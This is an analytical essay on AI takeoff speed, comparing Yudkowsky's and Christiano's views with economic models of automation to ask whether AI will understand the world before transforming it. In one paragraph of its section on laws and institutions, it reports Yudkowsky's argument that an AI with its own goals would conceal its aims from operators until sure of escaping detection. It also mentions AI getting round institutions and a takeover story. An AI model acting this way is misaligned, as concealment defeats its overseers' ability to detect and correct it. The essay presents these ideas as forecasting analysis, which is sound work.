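In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium on a squash court in Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in turn. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of

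1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

neutrons before the reaction dies out. With *k* at 0.999, that makes 1,000. With *k* at 1.001, the reaction doesn't die out. The number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations, so after 10,000 generations there are about 22,000 for each one at the start, and after 20,000 there are nearly 500 million. A difference of 0.2 per cent in *k* separates a reaction that fades from one that grows until something stops it.

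Yudkowsky uses this example against Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He agrees that AI will be mediocre first, in the same sense that the nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The mediocre stage could therefore be too short to matter.

To apply the model to AI research, let each neutron be an improvement to an AI system, and let *k* be the number of further improvements that the AI finds because of it. While *k* is below 1, research still depends on people, but AI multiplies the effect of whatever they discover:

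| Further improvements that AI finds per improvement (*k*) | Total improvements from one human discovery |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

How much warning people get depends on how *k* rises. If it starts at 0.5 and goes up by 0.1 a year, each human discovery leads to twice as many improvements as it would alone in the first year and ten times as many in the fifth. Progress would speed up visibly for years before AI could sustain it alone. If one discovery took *k* from 0.5 to 1.1 overnight, people would have no such warning. Fermi's pile was a gradual case, in which his team measured the neutrons as the layers went on and predicted which layer would make the pile critical.

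Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth either, because the rate also depends on how long each generation lasts. Fermi's pile reached a factor of about 1.0006 and took about two minutes to double its output. In AI research, a generation includes having an idea, testing it and often training a new model. If that takes three months and *k* is 1.001, the number of improvements would take about 173 years to double. A hard takeoff requires *k* well above 1 or very short generations.

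Yudkowsky has reasons to expect both. An AI could read its own source code and try out changes on copies of itself, which humans can't do. Someone with a working artificial brain could make one a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, and might run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster, so that a year of human thinking would take 53 minutes. But a fast thinker still has to wait for its experiments. If testing an idea means training a large model for a month, an AI that thinks of the idea in a second saves only the time a person would have taken to think of it.

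Research also differs from fission because discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. If the first doubling of an AI's ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take almost two years. If each later doubling takes 20 per cent longer instead, they take about 26 years. Even the accelerating case takes longer than a hard takeoff, which lasts months, unless the first doubling is quick. If the first doubling took a month, all ten would take almost two months.

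Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the usual pattern, in which a slightly worse version of a technology comes first and has almost as large an effect. He writes that he would be "pretty persuaded" if the case for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as the case for a jump in explosives. Physicists could measure how often neutrons split uranium and calculate how much uranium a bomb needed. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating *k* or predicting when it will pass 1.

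Yudkowsky draws a second estimate from human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. Because that is very short on an evolutionary timescale, he suggests that AI might be mediocre at self-improvement for about a month, or possibly an hour. Simple scaling gives roughly the same figure as his month, since 10,000 years is about 1/600 of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and 1/600 of the seventy-year history of AI research is about six weeks. But there is no obvious reason for AI research to progress in the same proportions as human evolution.

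Games give more direct but mixed evidence about how long AI takes to cross the human range. A chess program first matched amateurs in tournaments in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion 30 years later. Go programs were stuck at amateur level until AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. Yudkowsky stresses that AlphaGo used little new technology. But each game is a single domain, and the argument requires AI to cross the human range in science, economics and politics at nearly the same time.

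It might do so if all these fields depend on the same missing ability. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, suggests that any of a dozen factors could be the last one missing, and that an AI that gained it would pull ahead of other AIs as humans pulled ahead of other animals. They introduce these factors with "for all we know", so they are claiming that nobody can rule out such a threshold, which is much weaker than offering evidence that one exists. They think it "decently likely" that AI will improve itself into superintelligence with unprecedented speed, but they don't rest their case for danger on it.

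### Whether understanding "clicks"

AI might also cross the human range quickly if knowledge of the world is so interconnected that a learner understands very little until it suddenly understands nearly everything. For example, a whole newspaper report on a bank failure can confuse a reader who is missing just one idea, such as what a bond is, how interest rates affect its price, or why depositors might all want their money on the same day.

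Suppose that a text needs ten ideas, drawn at random from all the ideas there are, and that a reader follows it only if they know all ten. A reader who knows a share *p* of all ideas will follow a share *p*¹⁰ of such texts:

| Share of ideas the reader knows | Share of texts the reader follows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Learning the first half of the ideas brings almost no benefit, while learning the last fifth raises the share of texts the reader can follow from 11 per cent to 100 per cent. If following a text also teaches the reader new ideas, learning would speed up as the texts start to make sense. An AI on this curve could seem nearly useless for a long time and then overtake people in many fields at once.

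In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano considers a reader who understands 20 per cent of the world and so finds nearly every sentence on the internet confusing. In the model above, that reader would understand one text in ten million. He gives two reasons for thinking that real learning is different. Pieces of information, even on the internet, depend on one another much less than the argument requires, and he expects the knowledge that an AI generates for itself to be even less interdependent. Learners also improve their understanding of each subject by degrees, rather than grasping it either completely or not at all.

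Small changes to the model show how much these points matter. Suppose half of all ideas are about cooking and half are about physics, and each text needs ideas from only one of the two. A reader who knows all of cooking and no physics still knows half of all ideas, as before, but follows half of the texts instead of one in a thousand. Or suppose a reader gets some benefit from every idea they recognise. Someone who knows half the ideas then gets, on average, half the benefit of each text, and there is no sudden change.

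Christiano adds that some people may expect understanding to click because learning feels that way to them, though it doesn't to him. Even if the same progress helped an AI in many subjects at once, he would expect it to have a mediocre understanding of them all before it had a good one.

Yudkowsky replied that this had never been the argument. His claim is about a core of abilities that work on almost any subject. Evolution selected creatures that were good at understanding particular things, such as handaxes and rivals, and eventually happened to produce creatures that were good at understanding things in general. On this version, what matters is whether a learner has this core, not whether facts about bonds depend on facts about banks.

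The corrected argument is harder to refute, but it restates the comparison with chimpanzees without adding evidence. Yudkowsky also allows that gradient descent may work differently from evolution. Gradient descent trains today's neural networks by adjusting their numbers a little at a time to reduce errors. In 2021 he described it as memorising huge numbers of shallow, overlapping patterns, which gave systems a "weird pseudo-intelligence" in fields with plenty of data. He wrote that something between such systems and humans might be possible, but that nobody had seen it yet.

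His one example of a click in AI is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, when many abilities seemed to arrive together. But GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI also tested versions of intermediate size, and comparing only GPT-2 and GPT-3 could make steady improvement look like a jump.

### Laws and institutions

Yudkowsky explains that useful AI might still change little because technology is often not what holds the economy back. He gives the example of an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genome, and the American regulator authorised it in December. Designing it in an hour would have saved at most about two days out of eleven months.

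Yudkowsky expects the same in other industries. An AI that can drive won't get its cars onto the road if it can't win over officials. Flawless machine translation would remove one barrier to hiring people abroad but leave the immigration laws in place. Rich countries could already raise output a great deal by opening their borders and allowing more housing, but they choose not to. He argues that if building houses is illegal for people, it will be illegal for AI too. He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual course until there is an AI "over the threshold to bypass bureaucracy".

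Laws that keep AI out of hospitals and off building sites do little to slow AI research. Yudkowsky expects the first AGI to be a research prototype far more advanced than anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes a long time.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI with goals of its own would have a further reason to wait. If it can hide only 95 per cent of the meaning of what it does from its operators, they will probably catch it if it acts, so it does nothing. Once it is certain it can hide everything, it has no reason to hold back. This small increase in ability changes its behaviour completely, so people outside see no small rebellion before the large one. The argument holds only if the AI judges its own abilities well. An overconfident system would act too early and give people the warning that Yudkowsky expects them not to get.

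Much of the delay with the Covid vaccine was physical rather than bureaucratic. Moderna had to run trials on tens of thousands of people and expand its factories, and an AI that could persuade any official would still need to find out whether the vaccine was safe. Such physical delays hold back strong AI as well as weak AI. They are consistent with the case for understanding first, because they postpone the transformation while the AI keeps improving. But they make it less likely that the world would change within days of an AI getting past the officials.

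The vaccine also shows that institutions move faster when the stakes are high. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic. He complained that the regulator carried on at a "leisurely pace" and that rich countries stopped rushing to build vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. Both observations are fair, and together they suggest that institutions would slow weak AI down without stopping it. Christiano similarly thinks that today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so systems in between will take an intermediate length of time.

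Rules also differ between industries and countries. Most software doesn't need a regulator's approval, and a government that wants AI for its own army or police can change the rules. Suppose a country with a tenth of world output lets AI work freely and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world forbids it and grows by 3 per cent. After about nine and a half years, the first country would produce half of the world's output. One such country makes little difference to whether understanding comes before transformation if AI crosses the human range in a few months, but if the crossing takes twenty years, nearly every country has to keep its restrictions throughout for understanding to come first.

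Yudkowsky himself describes a way fairly crude AI could get around the barriers. A group might use language models on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more building. World output could then double over four years, so a large part of the transformation would happen before anyone built AGI. He presents this as science fiction and expects AGI to kill everyone in either case.

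### Whether getting round the barriers takes understanding

The last step of the argument goes from what an AI can do to what it understands. The AI in the Twitter story needs to be very good at persuasion, but it could be hopeless at biology, military planning or economics. It might have no idea what would happen to wages after the borders opened. Such an AI would fall well short of the best experts in most of the fields that affect how a transformation goes.

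Yudkowsky answers that doing such things quickly and on purpose, while institutions resist, takes a dangerous level of general intelligence, and that an AI with that much ability could improve itself far more if its operators let it run longer. He mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. The need for general intelligence is plausible when an AI has to outwit many different opponents in turn, because each will try something new. It is less plausible when one strong skill is enough, or when officials let the AI proceed because they want what it offers.

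The argument can still hold after an early breach if the takeoff is hard enough. Suppose an AI wins over a government in March, when it is still worse than the experts at most things. New laws pass in the autumn, and the factories they permit open two years later. If the AI overtakes the experts in May, it will understand the world better than people do long before transforming it. But the same breach could lead to a transformed world in which the experts are still ahead if the AI takes much longer to overtake them.

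The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI will cross the human range quickly, and even the sceptics don't rule that out. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but considers the question open. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff, as defined by his economic test, a probability of about a third. Christiano has put the probability of the more extreme course of events that Yudkowsky expects at 10 to 20 per cent.

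## The argument that soft takeoff leaves AI below humans while it transforms the world

If AI takes years to cross the range of human ability, systems still worse than experts have time to change the world. The argument that they will comes mostly from *Takeoff speeds*, where Christiano claims that someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds one that surpasses every expert, and that the slightly worse AI will be almost as useful. Its judgement may be weaker than a good engineer's or minister's, but its owners can run many copies of it quickly and cheaply, and so get more done than people with better judgement could. AI would then transform the world while still below humans in important respects.

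The claim about cheap copies is essential, since a slightly worse AI could still surpass every human.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

A slightly worse version of most things people want to build is easier to figure out, so if many people are trying, someone will probably finish the worse version first. Christiano applies the same reasoning to money. If a company could raise $20 billion to train an AI able to take over the world, he argues, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to spend $10 billion six months earlier on an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect the profits in the meantime.

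Much of the history of technology fits this pattern. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists chess engines, ships and computers among Christiano's examples of steady improvement, and notes that British output followed a smooth curve even through the industrial revolution. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that the time world output took to double fell from 223 years around 1820 to 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913, a factor of between two and three each time. The beginning of farming may be an exception, since AI Impacts found that the doubling time then plausibly fell by a factor of more than four.

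Yudkowsky replied in the 2021 discussion that important inventions often come from places where few people were looking. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with what the world spent on vehicles. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with access to Google's chips was trying to build a similar system. In such cases, a slightly worse version might have been possible without anyone having a reason to build it.

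Christiano answered that a leap like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory enters a field where only individual programmers or small teams had worked. He expected companies to spend hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars on AI, which would leave few big improvements that an outsider could make cheaply. He said that a jump in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

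Heavy spending makes a sudden leap less likely along the path everyone is following, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a leap from an idea everyone has overlooked. The worse version also has to arrive long enough before the better one to transform the world. An AI that arrives six months before a better one can earn a lot of money in that time, but it can't rebuild an economy.

### How useful a slightly worse AI would be

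Yudkowsky's main objection is that a precursor with 95 per cent of a technology often has far less than 10 per cent of the full technology's effect. His examples include chimpanzees, Bitcoin, Amazon and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version of AlphaFold wasn't accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, but the second was. He thinks a small advance in technology can greatly increase ability, and that a small increase in ability can produce a large change in the world.

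*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the researchers publish a paper in a third-tier journal. When it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, although the AI has improved at the same rate throughout.

Christiano answered that he had no strong view about precursors with 90 per cent of a technology. His claim is about performance, namely that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the decisive one. If one AI could improve itself into a superintelligence in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. On this reading, the first AlphaFold doesn't count against him, because its predictions were much worse than the second's, whatever share of the second's ideas it contained.

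Under this reply, a system counts as slightly worse only if it performs nearly as well, so it's hardly surprising that it is nearly as useful. Christiano then needs much stronger support for the claim that such systems come years earlier, and Yudkowsky's examples are relevant to that claim too.

The two men also disagreed about what to expect from AI programming tools. Christiano suggested in 2021 that their value might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. His position is hard to test on such tools because he denies that their usefulness has to rise smoothly but doesn't predict that it won't.

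A lot depends on whether people can fill the gaps that AI leaves. A car that drives itself for 95 per cent of every journey but may hand over control at any moment still needs a driver in the seat, so it saves no labour. A program that translates 95 per cent of a contract correctly and marks the doubtful sentences frees a translator to do other work for most of the day.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

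How much AI could achieve while people still do part of the work depends partly on whether the people it replaces can move to other tasks. Suppose a product takes ten tasks, every unit needs the same amount of each, and ten people do one task apiece. AI then takes over five of the tasks at negligible cost. If the five people who did them move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has two people and output doubles. If they can't move, perhaps because they lack the skills, each remaining task still has one person and output doesn't rise.

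In general, if AI does a share *a* of the tasks and people move to the rest, output multiplies by

1 / (1 − *a*).

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. A restaurant with too few waiters can partly make up for the shortage with better food. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when proportions are fixed and rises as more of one task becomes better able to make up for less of another. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) derives that when AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited and σ is below 1, a group of people can multiply their output by at most 1 / (1 − *a*) raised to the power 1 / (1 − σ). When σ is 0, this limit is 1 / (1 − *a*), as in the simple calculation for fixed proportions.

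Tadepalli applies his formula to AI research. He takes a σ of 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), a model of automation across the whole economy by the research group Epoch AI. With that value, the ceiling is much higher:

| Share of tasks that AI does | Output if people can't move | Output if people move (fixed proportions) | Highest possible output with σ at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.25 | about 1.8 |
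| 50% | 1 | 2 | about 6 |
| 80% | 1 | 5 | about 62 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | about 370 |

World output per person has grown somewhat more than tenfold since the early 1800s. Even if different kinds of work had to be done in fixed proportions, AI that did 90 per cent of the work could raise output about tenfold again while people did the remaining tenth. If that tenth included the most difficult decisions, AI would have transformed the economy while its judgement was still worse than ours.

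The timing of the growth is less favourable to the argument. Suppose tasks must be done in fixed proportions and AI takes over another 1 per cent of them every year. Output grows by about 1 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent when AI's share goes from 50 to 51 per cent, 11 per cent when it goes from 90 to 91, and 50 per cent when it goes from 97 to 98. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows the same pattern in simulations where full automation makes output a hundred times larger. The more the tasks depend on one another, the later the growth arrives. When they depend on one another heavily, most of the change comes when people are better than AI at very little.

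The calculation also leaves out capital and materials. In Davidson's model, if physical capital and technology stay the same, even unlimited thinking by AI raises world output only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might therefore raise output by much less than a factor of two.

Physical work can also limit growth in output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either people or machines to do unlimited amounts of it, or the value of each extra unit to rise without limit. The model assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power is finite, people may keep these jobs because automating them costs too much. If it is unlimited, they keep them only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated at any price. If production needed physical and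 other work in fixed proportions, half of all work were physical, and AI could do only the other half, output could at most double.

The sum also leaves out adoption, because it treats every task AI can do as one it already does. More elaborate models have a similar gap. *GATE* accounts for tasks that depend on one another and for resources in fixed supply, such as land. But its 2025 version leaves out laws that might keep AI from working as a judge or a lawyer, and it uses a single constant for how well AI can replace human labour.

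### Davidson's model

Davidson based his forecast on the idea that AI takes over work gradually. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does in a physical job. For a plumber, this includes working out where the leak is and how to move the wrench, but not physically turning it.

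Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He counted AI as able to do a task only if companies could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year and there were enough computer chips for AI to replace everyone who did the task.

The model assumes that AI can do more tasks when developers train it with more computing power or more efficient software. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every task would need between ten and a billion times as much effective computing power as AI able to do 20 per cent of them, most likely around ten thousand times as much. The rest of the model estimates how quickly developers achieve that increase.

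At first, spending on AI grows at roughly its usual rate. Then investors see impressive results, decide that AI matters, and increase spending as fast as a country increases its munitions spending in wartime. Davidson guessed that this faster growth would begin around 2034.

Meanwhile AI takes over part of the research into software and chips. The researchers it replaces move to tasks that it can't yet do, as in the sum above, so research speeds up. Better software and chips make the next AI more capable, and it takes over more of the research. Each remaining task now has more people working on it, so AI also has to do more to replace them. How much these tasks hold back the rest of the research depends on a number that Davidson took from similar economic cases, equivalent to a σ of about 0.67.

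Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs. In his central forecast, AI takes about three years to go from 20 to 100 per cent. He expected it to far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks one to twelve months after that.

That last step is so quick because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In one of Davidson's examples, a laboratory runs 100 million AI researchers, each as productive as a person, on a tenth of the computing power it used for training. He estimated that about 20,000 human researchers doubled the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 years of work. If the next doubling took a hundred times as much work, the 100 million AI researchers could do it in about two weeks by simple division, though Davidson estimated roughly a month.

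A rise from 20 to 100 per cent over three years would be a soft takeoff, but it leaves little time for AI below human level to transform the world. Suppose AI's share of tasks rises steadily over those years and tasks are done in fixed proportions. AI reaches 50 per cent, enough to double output, less than two years before it can do every cognitive task. It reaches 90 per cent, enough for a tenfold rise in output, only four and a half months before that point. Building the factories alone would take longer. Davidson says his figures for AI's impact leave out various possible delays.

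Later models give more weight to the tasks that AI can't do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys several in which the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve slow down everything else. The economist Charles Jones calls these parts weak links. In his model with Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but slowly improving human labour holds back growth. Weak links would give imperfect AI more time to spread through the economy before better AI arrived. However, in another 2026 model in the survey, growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

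### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Many cheap copies can make up for weaker judgement only on tasks where more attempts can replace better ones. Programming is often such a task because a computer can check the answer. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance that at least one works, and automatic tests can then find it. No such test can find the right answer among 300 opinions about whether a rival government will back down, and copies of one model may well share the same mistake.

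Economic models of AI research often leave out this difference. They multiply the number of researchers by their productivity, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Toby Ord makes a related criticism in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Several recent models treat the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Under some conditions, this feedback produces explosive growth. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the models describe AI becoming more plentiful but leave out any increase in its intelligence.

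A labour explosion alone would fit very well with the argument that transformation comes first, because the world would fill with cheap AI workers whose judgement was no better than before. But Ord considers these models something of a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make AI more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine the two. He also argues that growth can't become infinitely steep, as it does in some of these models, unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero.

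Tadepalli's own model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets more AI labour on some tasks, but human researchers still limit progress on the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. With a fixed number of people and chips, AI research keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

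Tadepalli then estimated both rates from recent data. When total research doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two that continued acceleration requires. The share of tasks that only people can do also shrinks by a factor of about 2.5. Because those tasks limit progress on all the others, this raises the ceiling on research about elevenfold. He repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of runs, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of runs.

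Tadepalli's central estimate counts against the idea that AI will be abundant before it is capable. In that estimate, AI becomes able to do new research tasks faster than it becomes cheap to run, so the laboratory is more likely to run short of AI labour than of AI ability.

Tadepalli's measure of ability has a weakness, though. He ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert, and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Choosing which experiment to run may take an experienced scientist ten minutes, while cleaning up the data may take a week, so by this measure AI masters the choice first. A system with poor judgement could therefore appear to have automated most of AI research. Within each task, Tadepalli also treats better work as equivalent to more work, so quantity can still make up for a lack of quality.

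### Drexler's services

Drexler expects modular AI, which might never need the broad understanding that people have. In his 2019 account of "comprehensive AI services", each system has limited time and resources for its job, and developing new services is divided into such jobs too. One system might collect data, another propose a design and a third test it. AI can then speed up AI research without any single system redesigning itself.

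A vaccination campaign could be run this way, with one service designing the vaccine, another planning the factory's shifts, a third predicting how many doses each town will need, and a fourth translating the leaflets. The design service doesn't need information about whether a town distrusts its health officials, and the factory service doesn't need information about what a virus is. People set the goal and notice when the services' work doesn't fit together. Services like these could transform medicine and manufacturing even if none of them had a broad understanding of the world.

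Some services need wide knowledge. A translator has to know a good deal about medicine, law and ordinary life to choose the right words. Drexler allows for this, but argues that a system can know a lot and still have a narrow job.

It is less clear whether the collection as a whole would understand the world better than people do. Suppose the forecasting service detects an unusual rise in one town's cases, and the design service identifies a mutation that would weaken the vaccine. An epidemiologist who saw both results might suspect that the mutation had appeared in that town. If no service combines the two results, people still understand the overall situation better. If someone adds a service that can query all the others and combine their answers, the collection might overtake the experts very soon afterwards, even if none of the existing services improves.

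Since Drexler wrote, the leading companies have mostly built general models that do many kinds of work, so narrow systems now seem a less natural form for advanced AI. But his account still shows that AI can affect much of the world without understanding it broadly.

### Where such AI might lag

AI could be behind people in several respects while it transformed the economy, and only some of them concern understanding:

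- Long tasks are mostly a matter of reliability. If an AI has a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it finishes an eight-hour job 43 per cent of the time and a forty-hour job less than 2 per cent of the time. It may know perfectly well how to do every part. People can often get round this by dividing the job and checking each piece.
- Learning on the job does concern understanding. A nurse who has worked on a ward for ten years knows which readings to distrust and which doctor to call. An AI that keeps nothing from one week to the next won't have that knowledge, however much medicine it learned in training. The problem gets worse when the world is changing quickly.
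- Novel situations test understanding most directly, because patterns from old cases may no longer hold. An AI that handles ordinary bank failures well may misjudge the first one that AI traders cause.
- Physical work mostly depends on bodies, sensors and control. A surgeon who loses the use of her hands still understands surgery. Some knowledge does come only from experiments, but an AI can learn from experiments that people carry out for it.
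- Judging what matters is a large part of understanding in science, business and politics. It includes seeing which research question is worth five years' work and which of forty risks a government should worry about. Extra copies are least helpful here, because it may take years to find out whether the judgement was good.

If robots arrive last, the opposite of what the argument predicts may happen. An AI that was already better than the experts at science, economics and politics would have to wait for the machines it needed to act on its knowledge.

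AI will transform the world before it understands it better than humans do only if it lags in judgement, in learning or in dealing with novelty, and people can make up for the weakness. How well they can do so depends on how much of this work there is and how many people can do it. If such judgements made up 5 per cent of all work, everyone could make them and AI did everything else, output could, by simple arithmetic, rise twentyfold.

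But good judgement may be scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives each kind of skill its own limited supply of workers. If only the people who already make these judgements can make them well, adding other workers doesn't help, and by the same calculation output doesn't rise. AI might still ease the shortage by preparing decisions that it can't make itself. For example, a minister who reads one good summary instead of forty reports can make more decisions in a day.

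## When takeoff speed and the order of events come apart

In a soft takeoff, AI could be widely used and still understand the world better than experts do before it transforms anything, if people adopt it slowly enough compared with how fast it improves. The usual view is that a soft takeoff makes AI important long before it is superhuman. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows one exception, a world where AI is "somehow not used in any practical applications", which is a much stronger condition than slow adoption.

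### A condition for understanding first

Suppose that a single number measures AI's capability, starting at 0 and rising by *s* points a year. At level *h*, AI understands the world better than the best experts do. At level *k*, it is capable enough to transform the world, and the transformation follows after a deployment lag of *L* years. (The arguments for hard and soft takeoff disagree about how far *k* is below *h*, or whether it is below it at all.) The dates of understanding and transformation are then

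*U* = *h* / *s* and *T* = *k* / *s* + *L*,

so understanding comes first exactly when

*h* − *k* < *s* × *L*.

The left side is the number of points AI still has to gain once it can transform the world. The right side is the number it gains while the world adopts it.

Let *h* be 100, *k* be 80 and *L* be two years. At 5 points a year, AI becomes capable of transforming the world in year 16, transforms it in year 18, and passes the experts in year 20. At 20 points a year, it becomes capable in year 4, passes the experts in year 5, and transforms the world in year 6. At 10 points a year, it passes the experts and transforms the world in the same year, year 10.

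| Threshold *k* | Lag *L* | At 5 points a year | At 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 years | understanding year 20, transformation year 18 | understanding year 5, transformation year 6 |
| 80 | none | understanding year 20, transformation year 16 | understanding year 5, transformation year 4 |
| 110 | none | understanding year 20, transformation year 22 | understanding year 5, transformation year 5.5 |

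Without a lag, takeoff speed changes when the two events happen but not their order, which depends only on whether *k* is below *h*. With a lag, faster progress favours understanding first, because AI gains more points during the lag. But if *k* is below *h*, understanding cannot lead by more than *L*. An overnight leap from 80 to 100 would put understanding only two years ahead. The transformation's lead has no such limit. At half a point a year, it would be 38 years.

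Both speeds in the example are soft takeoffs, yet the order of events differs between them. If "far beyond human" means level 200, AI takes 20 years to get there from level 100 at the slower speed and five years at the faster one. A six-month takeoff would require 200 points a year.

Progress needn't be steady either. In general, understanding comes first if AI gets from *k* to *h* in less time than the lag. When *k* is well below human level, AI makes much of that progress before takeoff begins, so the length of the takeoff alone doesn't determine which comes first.

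### How long deployment takes

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson separates a "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff". Bottlenecks and deployment decisions affect the impact takeoff more. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, he expects the speed of AI's impact to differ between fields, depending on regulation and on how scarce the necessary equipment is.

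Davidson's dates for capability already include up to a year for companies to adapt. If we use his dates in the inequality, including that time in *L* would count it twice.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect very powerful AI to take effect quickly, but they disagree about the systems that come before it. Christiano expects the lag between a system's arrival and its effect to shrink gradually. Suppose the lag is three years for a system at level 80 and falls by a tenth of a year with each further point, reaching zero at 110. If AI improves by 5 points a year, the system that arrives in year 16 transforms the world by year 19, a year before AI passes the experts. A better system wouldn't transform it sooner, because each extra point takes 0.2 years to develop and shortens the lag by only 0.1 years.

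At 20 points a year, each point takes 0.05 years. The system that arrives in year 4 would transform the world by year 7. But a system at level 110 arrives in year 5.5, while firms are still introducing the earlier one, and transforms the world at once. By then AI has been ahead of the experts for six months. So when progress is fast, understanding can come first even if better AI shortens the lag.

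Yudkowsky expects the lag to stay long until AI can act without permission, and then to vanish. He attributes much of it to "adoption lag and regulatory lag and bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries" (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

In the inequality, this raises *k* to the level at which AI can get round institutions and sets *L* to zero. If that level is above *h*, understanding comes first at any takeoff speed. If a system that is persuasive but otherwise ignorant could get round institutions, *k* is lower and the transformation could come first.

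Some of the lag may remain however capable AI becomes. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that greater intelligence helps a system choose which experiments to run but doesn't make each experiment faster. Suppose a company has to run five two-year drug trials, one after another. An AI that finds the right drug on the first attempt would need only one trial, but that trial would still take two years. Compulsory waits for official approval add a similar delay.

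*Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* summarises a story in which John Wentworth applied the same idea to a superintelligence taking over the world. In the story, organised human resistance and the need for physical resources hold the AI back more than any limit on its thinking.

By contrast, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* takes a lesson from Drexler's work that AI may have a large impact by bypassing an apparent bottleneck. For example, a health service might take ten years to approve an AI doctor while its patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot at home.

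The lag also depends on the kind of transformation. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in about two years. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, long before world output began to grow quickly. People with powerful AI, or the AI itself, might similarly change who governs the world well before anyone could rebuild its factories.

### What a single capability scale hides

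A single scale assumes that AI's power to transform the world grows in step with its understanding. If the two grow at different rates, *s*₁ for the abilities that transform the world and *s*₂ for understanding, then understanding comes first when

*h* / *s*₂ < *k* / *s*₁ + *L*.

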